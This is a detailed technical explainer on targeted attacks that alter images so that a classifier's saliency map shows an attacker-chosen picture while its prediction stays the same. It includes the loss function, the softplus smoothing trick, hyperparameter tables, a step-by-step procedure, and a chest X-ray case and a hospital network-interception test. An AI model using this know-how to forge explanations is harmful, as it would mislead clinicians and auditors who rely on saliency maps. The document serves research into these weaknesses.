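# Targeted manipulation of saliency maps: changing an image so that a network's explanation shows what an attacker chose

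## What a saliency map is and what it means to forge one

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image counted in a neural network's decision about it. In targeted manipulation, an attacker alters the image so slightly that a viewer sees no difference and the network returns nearly the same output, but the map now resembles a picture the attacker chose beforehand. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the attack in its general form in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The attack matters because people use saliency maps to check whether a network reached its answer for a good reason. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, recalls a classifier that detected horses by a horse photographer's watermark, a fault that accuracy figures alone would not have exposed.

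### The classifier, its output and its map

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, x, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding five to every logit changes none of them. In this report, g(x) is the network's output, whether logits or probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

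Each artificial neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result z through an activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and no curvature anywhere else. Attackers and defenders both use a smooth substitute, softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches ReLU as the parameter β grows.

A saliency map, h(x), is an array the size of the image that scores each pixel for its part in the output. It is also called an attribution map or explanation map. There is no agreed way to compute one. The simplest kind, the gradient map, is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in that pixel. Gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line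 from a baseline image, often a black one, to the input, then multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative signals to zero as they pass back through the network.

Other methods modify or replace the derivative. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns a fixed amount of relevance to the winning class and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, until all the relevance is on the pixels. PatternAttribution runs ordinary backpropagation with each weight multiplied by a pattern learned from data. Grad-CAM, which is popular in medical imaging, produces a coarser map. It weights the activations of a late layer by their average gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

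### Three conditions

Let h^t be the target map, the one the attacker wants the explanation method to produce, and δx the perturbation, the difference between the manipulated image and the original. Dombrowski and colleagues require three things of the manipulated image x + δx:

1. g(x + δx) ≈ g(x): the network's output stays approximately constant.
2. h(x + δx) ≈ h^t: the saliency map comes close to the target map.
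3. δx is small enough that a person does not notice it.

The first condition requires the probabilities of all the classes, not just the predicted label, to stay roughly the same, so that a user who reads the confidence as well as the diagnosis notices nothing odd. The other two conditions require measuring how similar two maps or two images are, and the literature mostly uses three measures. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences and is zero for a perfect match. Pearson correlation (PCC) measures whether two maps rise and fall together, regardless of scale, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Both equal 1 for identical images.

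The first two conditions can hold together because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input. The space of possible images is divided into a great many regions, and the gradient is constant within each. At a border between regions the logits are continuous but the gradient jumps, so a short step across a few borders can leave the output almost unchanged and still replace the gradient map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes this and lists the vulnerability as an established result, adding that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. That last claim is too strong for a fixed network, which has finitely many regions and therefore finitely many gradients. Experiments are needed to show whether any of those gradients is near a given target and within reach of a given image.

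*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) defines an ordinary adversarial example as an image altered within a small bound so that the network assigns it to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The saliency map of such an image often looks quite different from that of the clean original, so some researchers proposed using maps to detect adversarial examples. Targeted manipulation instead keeps the label the same and changes the map that such a detector relies on.

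An untargeted manipulation also leaves the predicted label unchanged, but it only moves the map away from the original, without the attacker choosing what the new map shows. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, built two such attacks. One lowers the scores of the pixels that initially ranked highest, and the other shifts the map's centre of mass as far as possible. More recently, *eXIAA* (2025) blends features of a second image into the first in a single step, which disrupts the explanation but barely changes the prediction scores. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily than targeted ones because many maps differ from the original, while a targeted attack must produce a map close to h^t.

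An attacker may also alter the network itself. Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained networks with a hidden trigger. Laying a Moiré pattern over a chest X-ray moves the saliency map to the border of the image without changing the prediction, and X-rays without the pattern get normal maps. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, study networks trained to give misleading maps with no loss of performance. The training exploits a mismatch between Grad-CAM, which uses one logit, and softmax, which depends only on differences between logits. These attacks require someone who can supply or replace the network, whereas changing the input leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing the network with a trusted copy would not reveal the attack.

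### A correct diagnosis with the wrong tissue highlighted

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a pathology image that a network correctly labels malignant. A clinician may use the saliency map to see which part of the tissue led to that label, and may even choose a biopsy site from it. If an attacker has moved the highlight, a biopsy guided by the map will sample the wrong tissue, and checking the label won't reveal the problem because the diagnosis is still correct.

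In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues did something close to this with chest X-rays. They trained two standard networks to recognise five findings, including atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and then altered 202 test images to pull the saliency map toward a square in the top right corner. In the case they illustrate, the predicted probability of atelectasis stayed at about 58.1% while the highlight moved toward the corner under all seven saliency methods they tried. Over the whole test set, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of patients with and without a finding, remained at 0.88. The new maps matched the target square with an average SSIM of 0.65 for Grad-CAM and between 0.74 and 0.94 for the other methods. Their similarity to the original maps fell to between 0.32 and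 0.54.

A saliency map that highlights a square in a corner is a proof of concept. A clinician would probably find it odd, so an attacker who meant harm would make the map highlight plausible-looking tissue, which may be harder or easier to do.

The same researchers tested whether experts could spot the altered images. After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two radiologists saw 270 test pairs, each an original and its altered copy. Of the test pairs, 150 came from the corner-square experiment and the rest from a companion experiment that changed the prediction and kept the map. The radiologist with 15 years of experience picked the altered image in 44.8% of pairs, and the one with two years did so in 23.3%. The researchers conclude that the changes are hard to see and suggest that experience helps. The first figure is consistent with changes that are hard to see, since guessing would give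 about 50%. The second is so far below 50% that, if every pair required an answer, the less experienced radiologist must have seen some difference and often mistaken the original for the altered copy. The third condition was therefore met less fully than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

### Who can reach the image

Noppel distinguishes three kinds of attacker. The first creates the input and submits it, the second intercepts it on the way to the network, and the third works in the hardware supply chain and arranges for the sensor to add a pattern. The third attacker never sees the image, and so cannot tailor the perturbation to it.

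Interception is plausible in a hospital. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a penetration test of a radiology department, done with the hospital's permission. The testers waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, found the CT scanner's room, and connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, between the scanner's workstation and the network that carries scans to the archive. They glued a 3D-printed logo of the scanner's manufacturer onto it to make it less conspicuous. They then scanned a medical dummy to verify that they could intercept and alter the scan. They also asked about encryption and learned that hospitals do not commonly encrypt this internal traffic. The testers were concerned with tampering with the scans themselves, but an attacker could use the same position on the network to change only the saliency map.

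The attacker needs access to both the image and the network. The 2019 attack is a white-box attack, which means it requires full access to the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only what the system returns and has a harder task.

### From a drawn cat to an arbitrary target

In 2017 Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made a hand-drawn cat appear in the saliency map of a handwritten digit. Their network was small, three layers of 1,024 neurons, and classified the digits of the MNIST collection with 98.3% accuracy. The trick requires no optimisation at all. Add the same array m to every image, and subtract wᵀm from the bias b of each first-layer neuron, where w stands for that neuron's weights. The neuron's sum becomes

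wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b,

which is what it was before, and so every later layer and the output are the same too. The gradient has not changed either. Gradient × input, however, now multiplies that gradient by x + m, and the shift leaks into the map. To get a chosen picture ŝ for one particular digit, one solves (x + m) × ∂g/∂x = ŝ, pixel by pixel, and finds m = ŝ / (∂g/∂x) − x.

Kindermans and colleagues limited m to the range from −0.3 to 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1; without the limit, the map would have shown only the cat. The cat appeared in gradient × input, in integrated gradients with either of two baselines, and in LRP. It did not appear in PatternAttribution, because that method derives its patterns from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not change. Such shifts also don't affect plain gradient maps or guided backpropagation, because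 these methods never multiply by the input. Integrated gradients can be made to withstand a uniform shift in brightness by using the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, since the baseline then shifts with the images. This does not work when the shift has a shape, such as a checkerboard or a cat.

This demonstration meets the first of the three conditions exactly and the second in part. It fails the third because a shift of up to 0.3 is easy to see, and because it works only on a network whose biases someone has altered to match. Kindermans and colleagues granted that a person looking at the map would notice the cat. They worried more about audio and language models, where nobody can inspect an explanation at a glance.

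The same year Ghorbani and colleagues left the network fixed and kept the change to each pixel within a small bound. They tried two untargeted attacks and a third that concentrates the map's scores in a region chosen in advance, so the attacker can influence where the highlight falls but not its shape. In 2018 Zhang, Wang and colleagues made images that receive both a wrong label and a map of the attacker's choosing. Dombrowski and colleagues then met all three conditions together in 2019, with an unmodified network, a nearly constant output, and any target map the attacker likes. Their opening illustration is a photograph whose saliency map, after the attack, reads "this explanation was manipulated".

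Later work extends the attack beyond the kind of classifiers used in 2019. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) applies targeted manipulation to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and again preserves the predictions. The attack assumes a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows only part of the system.

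## The loss that pulls the map toward a target

Dombrowski and colleagues put the first two of their three conditions into a single number, the loss, and alter the image step by step to make that number smaller. If x_adv stands for the manipulated image x + δx, the loss is

L = ‖h(x_adv) − h^t‖² + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖².

The expression ‖a − b‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of a and b. The map term, on the left, is zero when the explanation method returns the target map for the manipulated image. It compares the maps pixel by pixel, so a copy of the target shifted ten pixels to the left still scores badly. The output term, on the right, is zero when the network returns the same output for the manipulated image as for the original. The positive number γ sets how much accuracy in the map the attacker will give up to keep the output steady. The attack changes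 only x_adv, not the network's weights, the target or the original output g(x), although the attacker computes the loss on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU.

An attacker who cared only about the label could replace the output term with a weaker one. Dombrowski and colleagues did not, because the earlier attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues preserved the label but often changed the rest of the output considerably. If the network's confidence in "dog" drops from 95% to 55%, for example, the new map may accurately describe a network that now responds to the image differently, and it is unclear whether the explanation method or the network is at fault. If the output hardly changes, the new map is much harder to blame on the network.

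### Making the target

In most of the 2019 experiments, the target is another image's map. Dombrowski and colleagues draw two photographs at random from ImageNet, compute the saliency map of one, and alter the other until its map looks the same. In their main illustration, a photograph of a dog is altered to produce the map of a cat photograph. They compute the target map with the explanation method under attack, so the target for an attack on LRP is the cat's LRP map.

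The target can also be a drawn picture, as in the example with the written message. Unlike a borrowed map, which the explanation method has already produced for one input, a drawing of crisp lettering on an empty background may not be the map of any image. How close an attacker can get to it depends on the explanation method.

Before comparing two maps, Dombrowski and colleagues add the absolute values of each pixel's three colour scores, so scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 for red, green and blue become 0.6. They then divide each pixel's score by the total over all pixels, so that the map sums to one. A drawn target needs the same division to be comparable with the map. If the letters of a message cover 5,000 pixels, each of those pixels gets 1/5,000 and all the others get zero. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) likewise defines a feature's relative importance as its absolute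 score divided by the sum of all absolute scores.

This preparation makes the attacker's job easier. Scores of −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 also become 0.6, so the attacker doesn't have to match whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The division also removes the overall scale, making a gradient map identical to the same map multiplied by ten, so the attacker has to reproduce only the pattern. This is reasonable when the user sees a normalised picture without signs, which is common, but a user who saw the raw scores might notice that their total had doubled.

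Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, worked with maps that keep their signs and their scale. They attacked a variant of LRP, whose pixel scores add up to roughly the logit under explanation. A target taken from another image has that other image's total. Chormai and colleagues therefore multiply the target by

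(sum of the original map) / (sum of the target map).

If the original scores add up to 12 and the target's to 30, every target score is multiplied by 0.4. Without this step, the map term would push the total relevance toward 30 when the image's class score supplies about 12, so it would conflict with the output term. The ratio makes sense only when both totals are positive and well away from zero, which should be true here because each map explains its own image's class.

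They tested this on 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, taking the targets from random images of other classes. The total relevance after the attack correlated strongly with the total before it, and the manipulated maps were on average closer to the rescaled targets than to the original maps. So the attack does not depend on discarding the scale, at least for this method and this class of image.

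### Holding the logits or the probabilities fixed

The g in the output term can stand for the logits or the softmax probabilities, and the choice affects what the attacker may change. Chormai and colleagues compare probabilities. Dombrowski and colleagues compare logits when they extend the attack to four network architectures, and they point out that keeping the logits nearly constant also keeps the probabilities nearly constant. Nearly constant probabilities don't guarantee nearly constant logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

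Take a network with three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1 for the original image, and consider two manipulated versions of it:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Squared change in logits | Squared change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 3, 1 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | – | – |
| All logits up by 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 12 | 0 |
| Top logit down by 1, middle logit up by 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 48.8%, 48.8%, 2.4% | 2 | 0.28 |

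A penalty on the logits is six times larger for the shift common to all logits than for the change that produces a tie between two classes, even though a user who reads the probabilities would notice only the tie.

Holding only the probabilities fixed, instead of the logits, frees the attacker from just one condition. With 1,000 classes, fixing the logits exactly imposes 1,000 conditions on the 150,528 numbers in the image, and fixing the probabilities imposes 999, since they must add up to one. The attacker gains more room when the network gives one class nearly all the probability. If the logits are (20, 5, 1) and the top one drops to 15, the probability of that class falls only from 99.99997% to 99.995%. The squared change is 25 in the logits and about four billionths in the probabilities, so an output term built on probabilities would barely increase.

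Many saliency maps explain a single logit. If that logit has fallen from 20 to 15, some of the change in the map may correctly reflect the lower score, even though the probabilities look the same. An experiment meant to show that an explanation method is unreliable should therefore hold fixed the quantity that the map explains. Fixed probabilities are enough to deceive a user who sees only percentages. The rescaling by Chormai and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because under LRP a map that keeps its total relevance also roughly keeps its logit.

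In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) adapted the loss for an attacker who has no access to gradients. They describe the output term as a comparison of probability vectors, but their pseudocode compares logits, so anyone who wants to reproduce such an attack has to check the code.

### A factor of a hundred billion

The formula has one weight, γ, but the supplement to the 2019 paper lists two factors for each experiment. For all six explanation methods, the map error is multiplied by 10¹¹ and the other error by 10⁶. In the runs on four architectures, the factors are 10¹¹ and 10.

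The first factor is large because the map is normalised. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 entries, and if they sum to one, the average entry is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If every pixel is wrong by as much as the average entry, the map is badly off, but the mean squared error is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying by 10¹¹ raises this to 40, which is large enough to matter alongside the output term. Plain gradient descent also moves the image in proportion to the slope of the loss, so without a large factor somewhere the image would hardly change.

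The same arithmetic explains why Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the map error by 10⁷ on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels. A map of that size has 1,024 entries averaging about 10⁻³, and an error of that average size at every pixel has a mean square of roughly 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by 10⁷ gives about 10. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues likewise lower the factor from 10¹¹ on ImageNet to 10⁷ on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are also 32 by 32 pixels.

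It is less clear what the second factor multiplies. According to the supplement, the two factors weight the mean squared error of "the heatmaps and the images respectively". Read literally, this means the second factor would penalise the difference between the manipulated image and the original. The loss would then have no output term, but the formula in the paper includes one.

The wording is almost certainly loose, and the factor multiplies the output term. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, who say they follow the 2019 work in balancing the two terms, explicitly multiply the prediction loss by 10⁶. The magnitudes also support this reading. If the manipulated image differs from the original by a hundredth of the brightness range at every pixel, the mean squared error between the images is 10⁻⁴. A factor of 10 raises that to only 0.001, which is negligible beside a map term of 40. If the logits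 move by one unit on average, the same factor gives a penalty of 10, which is large enough to matter.

The factors 10⁶ and 10 probably differ because they apply to different outputs. According to the supplement, the runs with the factor 10 hold the logits constant. The runs with 10⁶ may hold the probabilities constant instead. Moving 0.1 of probability from one class to another gives a squared change of 0.02, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ when averaged over 1,000 classes, and multiplying that by 10⁶ gives 20. Both factors would then make the output term roughly comparable in size to the map term. This is an inference from the magnitudes. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also use 10⁶, but this does not settle the question because their paper is ambiguous about whether it uses logits or probabilities.

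On that reading, we can also work out γ. The formula sums squared errors, while the supplement averages them over 50,176 pixels in one term and 1,000 classes in the other, so the factors 10¹¹ and 10⁶ correspond to a γ of about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The weight is this small because the map's entries are tiny in the units used, not because the attack neglects the output.

### What keeps the change small

The loss has no term for the size of δx, so it does not enforce the third condition, that the change be too small to notice. Suppose the target is the map of a second photograph, and the attacker submits that photograph in place of the original. The map term is then exactly zero. If the original shows a dog and the second photograph shows a cat, the output term is large and rules out the swap. But if both show dogs and the network happens to give them the same output, the whole loss is zero, even though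 the photographs have only their subject in common.

In practice the search does not get that far. It starts at the original image, where the output term is zero, and lowers the loss in small steps, so it tends to settle on a nearby image that is good enough. It also stops after a fixed number of steps, between 500 and 1,500 for the six methods. After each step, Dombrowski and colleagues clamp the image by resetting any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. This ensures that the result is a proper image but does little to keep it close to the original, since a pixel at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 can still move to either end.

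That the 2019 perturbations were small is therefore an experimental result, which Dombrowski and colleagues confirmed afterwards by comparing the images with MSE, PCC and SSIM. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also list closeness to the original image among their conditions, but they leave it out of their loss and start their search from the original image.

Alternatively, the attacker can limit the perturbation explicitly. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* treats the attack as a constrained problem, with one constraint on the range of the perturbation and another that preserves the prediction. A common limit allows each pixel to change by at most ε. With ε = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.40 must stay between 0.37 and 0.43, and after every step the attacker resets any value outside the interval to its nearest edge. The attacker can also minimise the size of the perturbation. *eXIAA*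 notes that Carlini and Wagner did this for attacks on the prediction, looking for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. For attacks on the map, the simplest equivalent would be a third term in the loss, proportional to ‖δx‖².

Limiting the change at every pixel prevents large changes at a few pixels, which a limit on the average difference does not. A mean squared difference of 10⁻⁴ between two images could come from a change of 0.01 at every pixel, which few people would see, or from a change of 0.1 at one pixel in a hundred, which might show up as specks. However, with a limit on every pixel, the search may reach the limit before the map resembles the target. Using the same limit everywhere is also a crude model of human sight, because a change that is hard to see in grass can stand out against a clear sky.

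Without a common limit on how much the images can change, results for different explanation methods are harder to compare. If one method's maps end up closer to their targets than another's, the method may be easier to manipulate, or the search may have altered the images more. The similarity between a map and its target therefore means little without a measure of how much the image changed.

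## How the image is optimised when ReLU gives no signal

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, then brightens or darkens the pixel to lower the loss. This fails for the map term on an ordinary ReLU network. The map is already a first derivative, so the gradient of the map term depends on the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere.

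For a gradient map h = ∂g/∂x, leaving out the normalisation, the slope of the map term in pixel j is

∂/∂x_j ‖h − h^t‖² = 2 Σ_i (h_i − h_i^t) · ∂²g/∂x_i∂x_j.

Every summand contains a second derivative, and inside one linear region of the network all of these are zero, however far the map is from the target. Taking absolute values and normalising the map doesn't change this, because the gradient they are applied to is constant in the region. The output term also has zero gradient at the start, because g(x_adv) equals g(x) there and the squared difference is at its minimum. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore exactly zero at the original image, so gradient descent never changes the image.

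The information the attacker needs is at ReLU's kinks. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) treats the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of one. A search that computes the slope at one image at a time will almost never land on such a spike. As the image changes, the map term stays constant except for sudden jumps, like a staircase.

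The problem is slightly different for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Gradient × input has a non-zero slope on a ReLU network, because a brighter pixel gets a proportionally larger score. But descent along that slope alone would change the brightness of the pixels and leave the gradient as it was. Doubling a pixel's raw score this way would require doubling its value, which a viewer would notice. LRP is largely unaffected because its rules don't explicitly use the second derivative of ReLU.

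Another exception arises when the map explains a probability instead of a logit, because the softmax function is itself curved. Zhang and colleagues define their gradient map with the class probability and call its matrix of second derivatives all-zero for ReLU networks, which is not quite right. The softmax's curvature is of limited use to an attacker, though, because within one linear region the map of a probability can only be a weighted sum of the logits' gradient maps, which stay fixed.

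### Two pixels and one kink

A network with two inputs can show the problem. Let g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which a single ReLU can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the image (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient map is (1, 0), since only the larger pixel affects the output. Suppose the attacker wants the map (0, 1).

The image (0.50, 0.51) is a perfect solution. Its output is still 0.51, its map is (0, 1), and the perturbation (−0.01, 0.01) is only about 0.014 long. Gradient descent cannot find it because the map term starts at (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 and stays there as long as x₁ is larger than x₂. The term's slope is therefore zero whether the pixels differ by 0.01 or by 0.0001.

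### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2019 attack by replacing each ReLU with softplus during the search, while keeping the weights the same. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps. The second derivative of softplus is positive everywhere and never exceeds β/4, a bound given in the 2020 paper.

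The area under that second derivative is 1 for every β, because the slope always rises from 0 to 1. So β only determines how widely softplus spreads the spike. With β = 100, the second derivative peaks at 25, and nearly all of its area lies within 0.05 of the kink. With β = 1, the peak is 0.25, and the same share of the area lies within 5 of the kink.

In the two-pixel network, the smoothed output is x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient map is (s, 1 − s), where s is the slope of softplus at x₁ − x₂. At the starting image with β = 100, βz equals 1 and s is 0.731, so the map is (0.731, 0.269). For the target (0, 1) the map term is s² + (1 − s − 1)² = 2s², and its slope in x₁ − x₂ is

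4 · s · β · s · (1 − s) = 4 × 0.731 × 100 × 0.731 × 0.269 ≈ 57,

where ReLU gives zero. The positive sign means that the attacker should reduce x₁ − x₂, by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. With a learning rate of about 0.00017, a single step of gradient descent leads from (0.51, 0.50) almost exactly to (0.50, 0.51). When the attacker puts ReLU back, the map there is (0, 1).

The choice of β matters a great deal, as the same calculation for other values shows:

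| Activation | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) | Slope of the map term at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.50 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 5.2 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 57 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 0.18 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

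With β = 1, the move that completely reverses the ReLU map changes each entry of the smoothed map by only 0.005. The smoothed network also approximates the original poorly, giving an output of about 1.20 instead of 0.51. (Dombrowski and colleagues also use softplus as a defence, because it can make maps less sensitive to small changes.) With β = 1,000, the maps are nearly those of ReLU, but the slope is too, because the starting image is too far from the kink, relative to the width of the spike, to give the search much of a signal.

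In a real network, neurons lie at different distances from their kinks. With a low β, even neurons far from their kinks affect the slope that the search follows, but the map differs from the one the user will see. A high β makes the map accurate, but then only neurons close to their kinks affect the slope.

### The schedule and the full procedure

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore start with a low β and raise it during the search:

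β(t) = β₀ (β_e/β₀)^(t/T),

where t is the current step, T the total number of steps, and β₀ and β_e the first and last values. They mostly use β₀ = 10 and β_e = 100. Over 1,500 steps, β then grows by about 0.15% per step and reaches 32 at the halfway point. They justify the schedule by experience, reporting slightly better results with it and adding that it is not essential. The trade-off between reach and accuracy is a likely reason why it helps.

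For DenseNet-121, a classifier with 121 layers, they raise both values threefold, to 30 and 300, because at lower values its softplus maps do not resemble its ReLU maps. The network's depth is probably the reason, since softplus exceeds ReLU by up to (log 2)/β, which is 0.069 for β = 10, and these errors can build up from layer to layer.

The whole attack then runs as follows.

1. Choose the image x and the normalised target map h^t, and record the network's output g(x).
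2. Make a copy of the network with softplus in place of every ReLU and the weights unchanged. Set x_adv = x.
3. Set β to its value for the current step.
4. Run x_adv through the copy to get the output, compute its saliency map, normalise the map, and compute the loss.
5. Differentiate the loss with respect to every pixel of x_adv, multiply the result by the learning rate, and subtract it from x_adv.
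6. Clamp every pixel to the valid range.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until t reaches T.
8. Put ReLU back. Compute the output and the map of x_adv on the original network, and compare them with g(x) and h^t. Compare x_adv with x as well.

Differentiating the loss in step 5 takes just one more backward pass through the network, because the loss is a single number built from the gradient, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper. The attacker never has to compute the full matrix of second derivatives, which has about 23 billion entries for an image with 150,528 numbers. For a gradient map, each iteration of the attack therefore takes one forward pass and about two backward passes.

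The supplement to the 2019 paper gives these settings for ImageNet. The main experiments use VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the attack for gradient maps on the other three networks, which are standard classifiers.

| Network | Explanation method | Steps | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 1,500 | 0.001 | 10 to 100 |
| VGG-16 | Gradient × input | 1,500 | 0.001 | 10 to 100 |
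| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 500 | 0.005 | 10 to 100 |
| VGG-16 | Guided backpropagation | 1,500 | 0.001 | 10 to 100 |
| VGG-16 | PatternAttribution | 1,500 | 0.002 | 10 to 100 |
| VGG-16 | LRP | 1,500 | 0.0002 | no schedule |
| AlexNet | Gradient | 4,000 | 0.001 | 10 to 100 |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient | 2,000 | 0.001 | 10 to 100 |
| DenseNet-121 | Gradient | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 30 to 300 |

The main text gives "a few thousand iterations", but the supplement lists at most 1,500 for VGG-16. The number of steps also doesn't reflect the amount of computation. Integrated gradients needs only 500 steps, but Dombrowski and colleagues approximate its integral with 30 points between a black baseline and the image, and each point requires its own gradient. One manipulated image therefore takes 15,000 gradients, ten times as many as the attack on a plain gradient map. The learning rates only suit the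 large factors in the loss, so reusing the rates means reusing the factors too.

### Earlier and alternative ways of smoothing

Ghorbani and colleagues described the substitution in a footnote to their 2017 algorithm. The gradient they need is always zero in ReLU networks, so they calculate it with softplus, and the resulting images also work against the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues added the schedule for β in 2019.

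Ghorbani and colleagues also update the image differently. In each of 300 steps, they use only the sign of the slope and move every pixel by 0.5, subject to a limit on the total change per pixel. In the two-pixel example, slopes of 0.50 and 57 would therefore produce the same update. This makes the attack less sensitive to β, although a badly chosen β can still give some pixels the wrong sign. Of the images that kept the original label, they return the one whose map changed most, in case the final steps make the result worse.

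Zhang and colleagues, in 2018, left the activation function alone and smoothed only its slope during backpropagation. They replaced the slope of ReLU with

h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and h(z) = z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0,

where τ is a small constant such as 10⁻⁴. (This h is a function of one neuron's input, not the saliency map.) The forward pass still uses ReLU, so the output is exact throughout the search, and only the map is approximate. In the two-pixel network, the map at the start would be (0.707, 0.293), close to the one that softplus gives with β = 100.

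The derivative of this function is τ/(z² + τ)^(3/2) on both sides of zero. At a distance of 0.5 from the kink, it is still about 8 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the second derivative of softplus with β = 100 has dropped to 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Because it fades much more slowly, neurons far from their kinks can still contribute to the slope without a schedule.

The formula has a flaw, at least as printed. Its value rises to 1 just below zero, drops to 0 at zero and then rises again, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In the two-pixel example, optimisation with very small steps would stop where x₁ = x₂ because the smoothed map already equals the target there, even though the ReLU map has not yet flipped. Larger steps would jump over this point.

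Zhang and colleagues found that their function significantly outperformed both the plain slope of ReLU and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), in attacks on gradient maps. But the sigmoid is the slope of softplus with β = 1, a value far below those in the 2019 schedule. Their comparison is therefore good evidence against smoothing too much, but provides little evidence about whether their function is better than softplus with β = 100.

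Researchers have met the same obstacle outside this attack. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) measure how far the importance of one input depends on another. This also requires second derivatives, so they replace ReLU with softplus in trained networks without retraining them. They credit the 2019 paper with a proof that the swap barely changes the outputs and the maps, but the 2019 supplement supports this with measurements, and only for large β. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses softplus while altering a network's weights instead of an image, then restores ReLU before evaluating the attack.

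### Testing on the original network

The last step of the procedure matters because the user's system still runs on ReLU, and the softplus copy can make the attack look more or less successful than it is. If the search in the two-pixel example stopped at (0.5055, 0.5045), the copy with β = 100 would return the map (0.525, 0.475), almost halfway to the target, but the original network would still return (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51), the copy's map is (0.269, 0.731), still short of the target, although the original network already returns the target exactly.

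*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* trains its networks with softplus and uses those same networks for the attack, the explanations and the defence. This is a consistent way to study softplus networks, but it does not show how well the same attack and defence would work on a ReLU network.

Replacing ReLU with softplus is still current practice. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, attacked the maps of six image classifiers. For the networks with ReLU, they used softplus only during the search, and they calculated every result on the original network. Their attack is untargeted. It takes 100 steps from each of three random starting points near the image, looking for an image with the same predicted class whose map is least like the original map.

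Many newer networks don't need the substitution. Four of the six, including the vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3, use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth activation functions shaped roughly like ReLU. The second derivative of GELU peaks at about 0.8, as does that of softplus with β a little above 3, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow from the start. The other two are ResNet101, which is piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4, which combines ReLU with smooth components.

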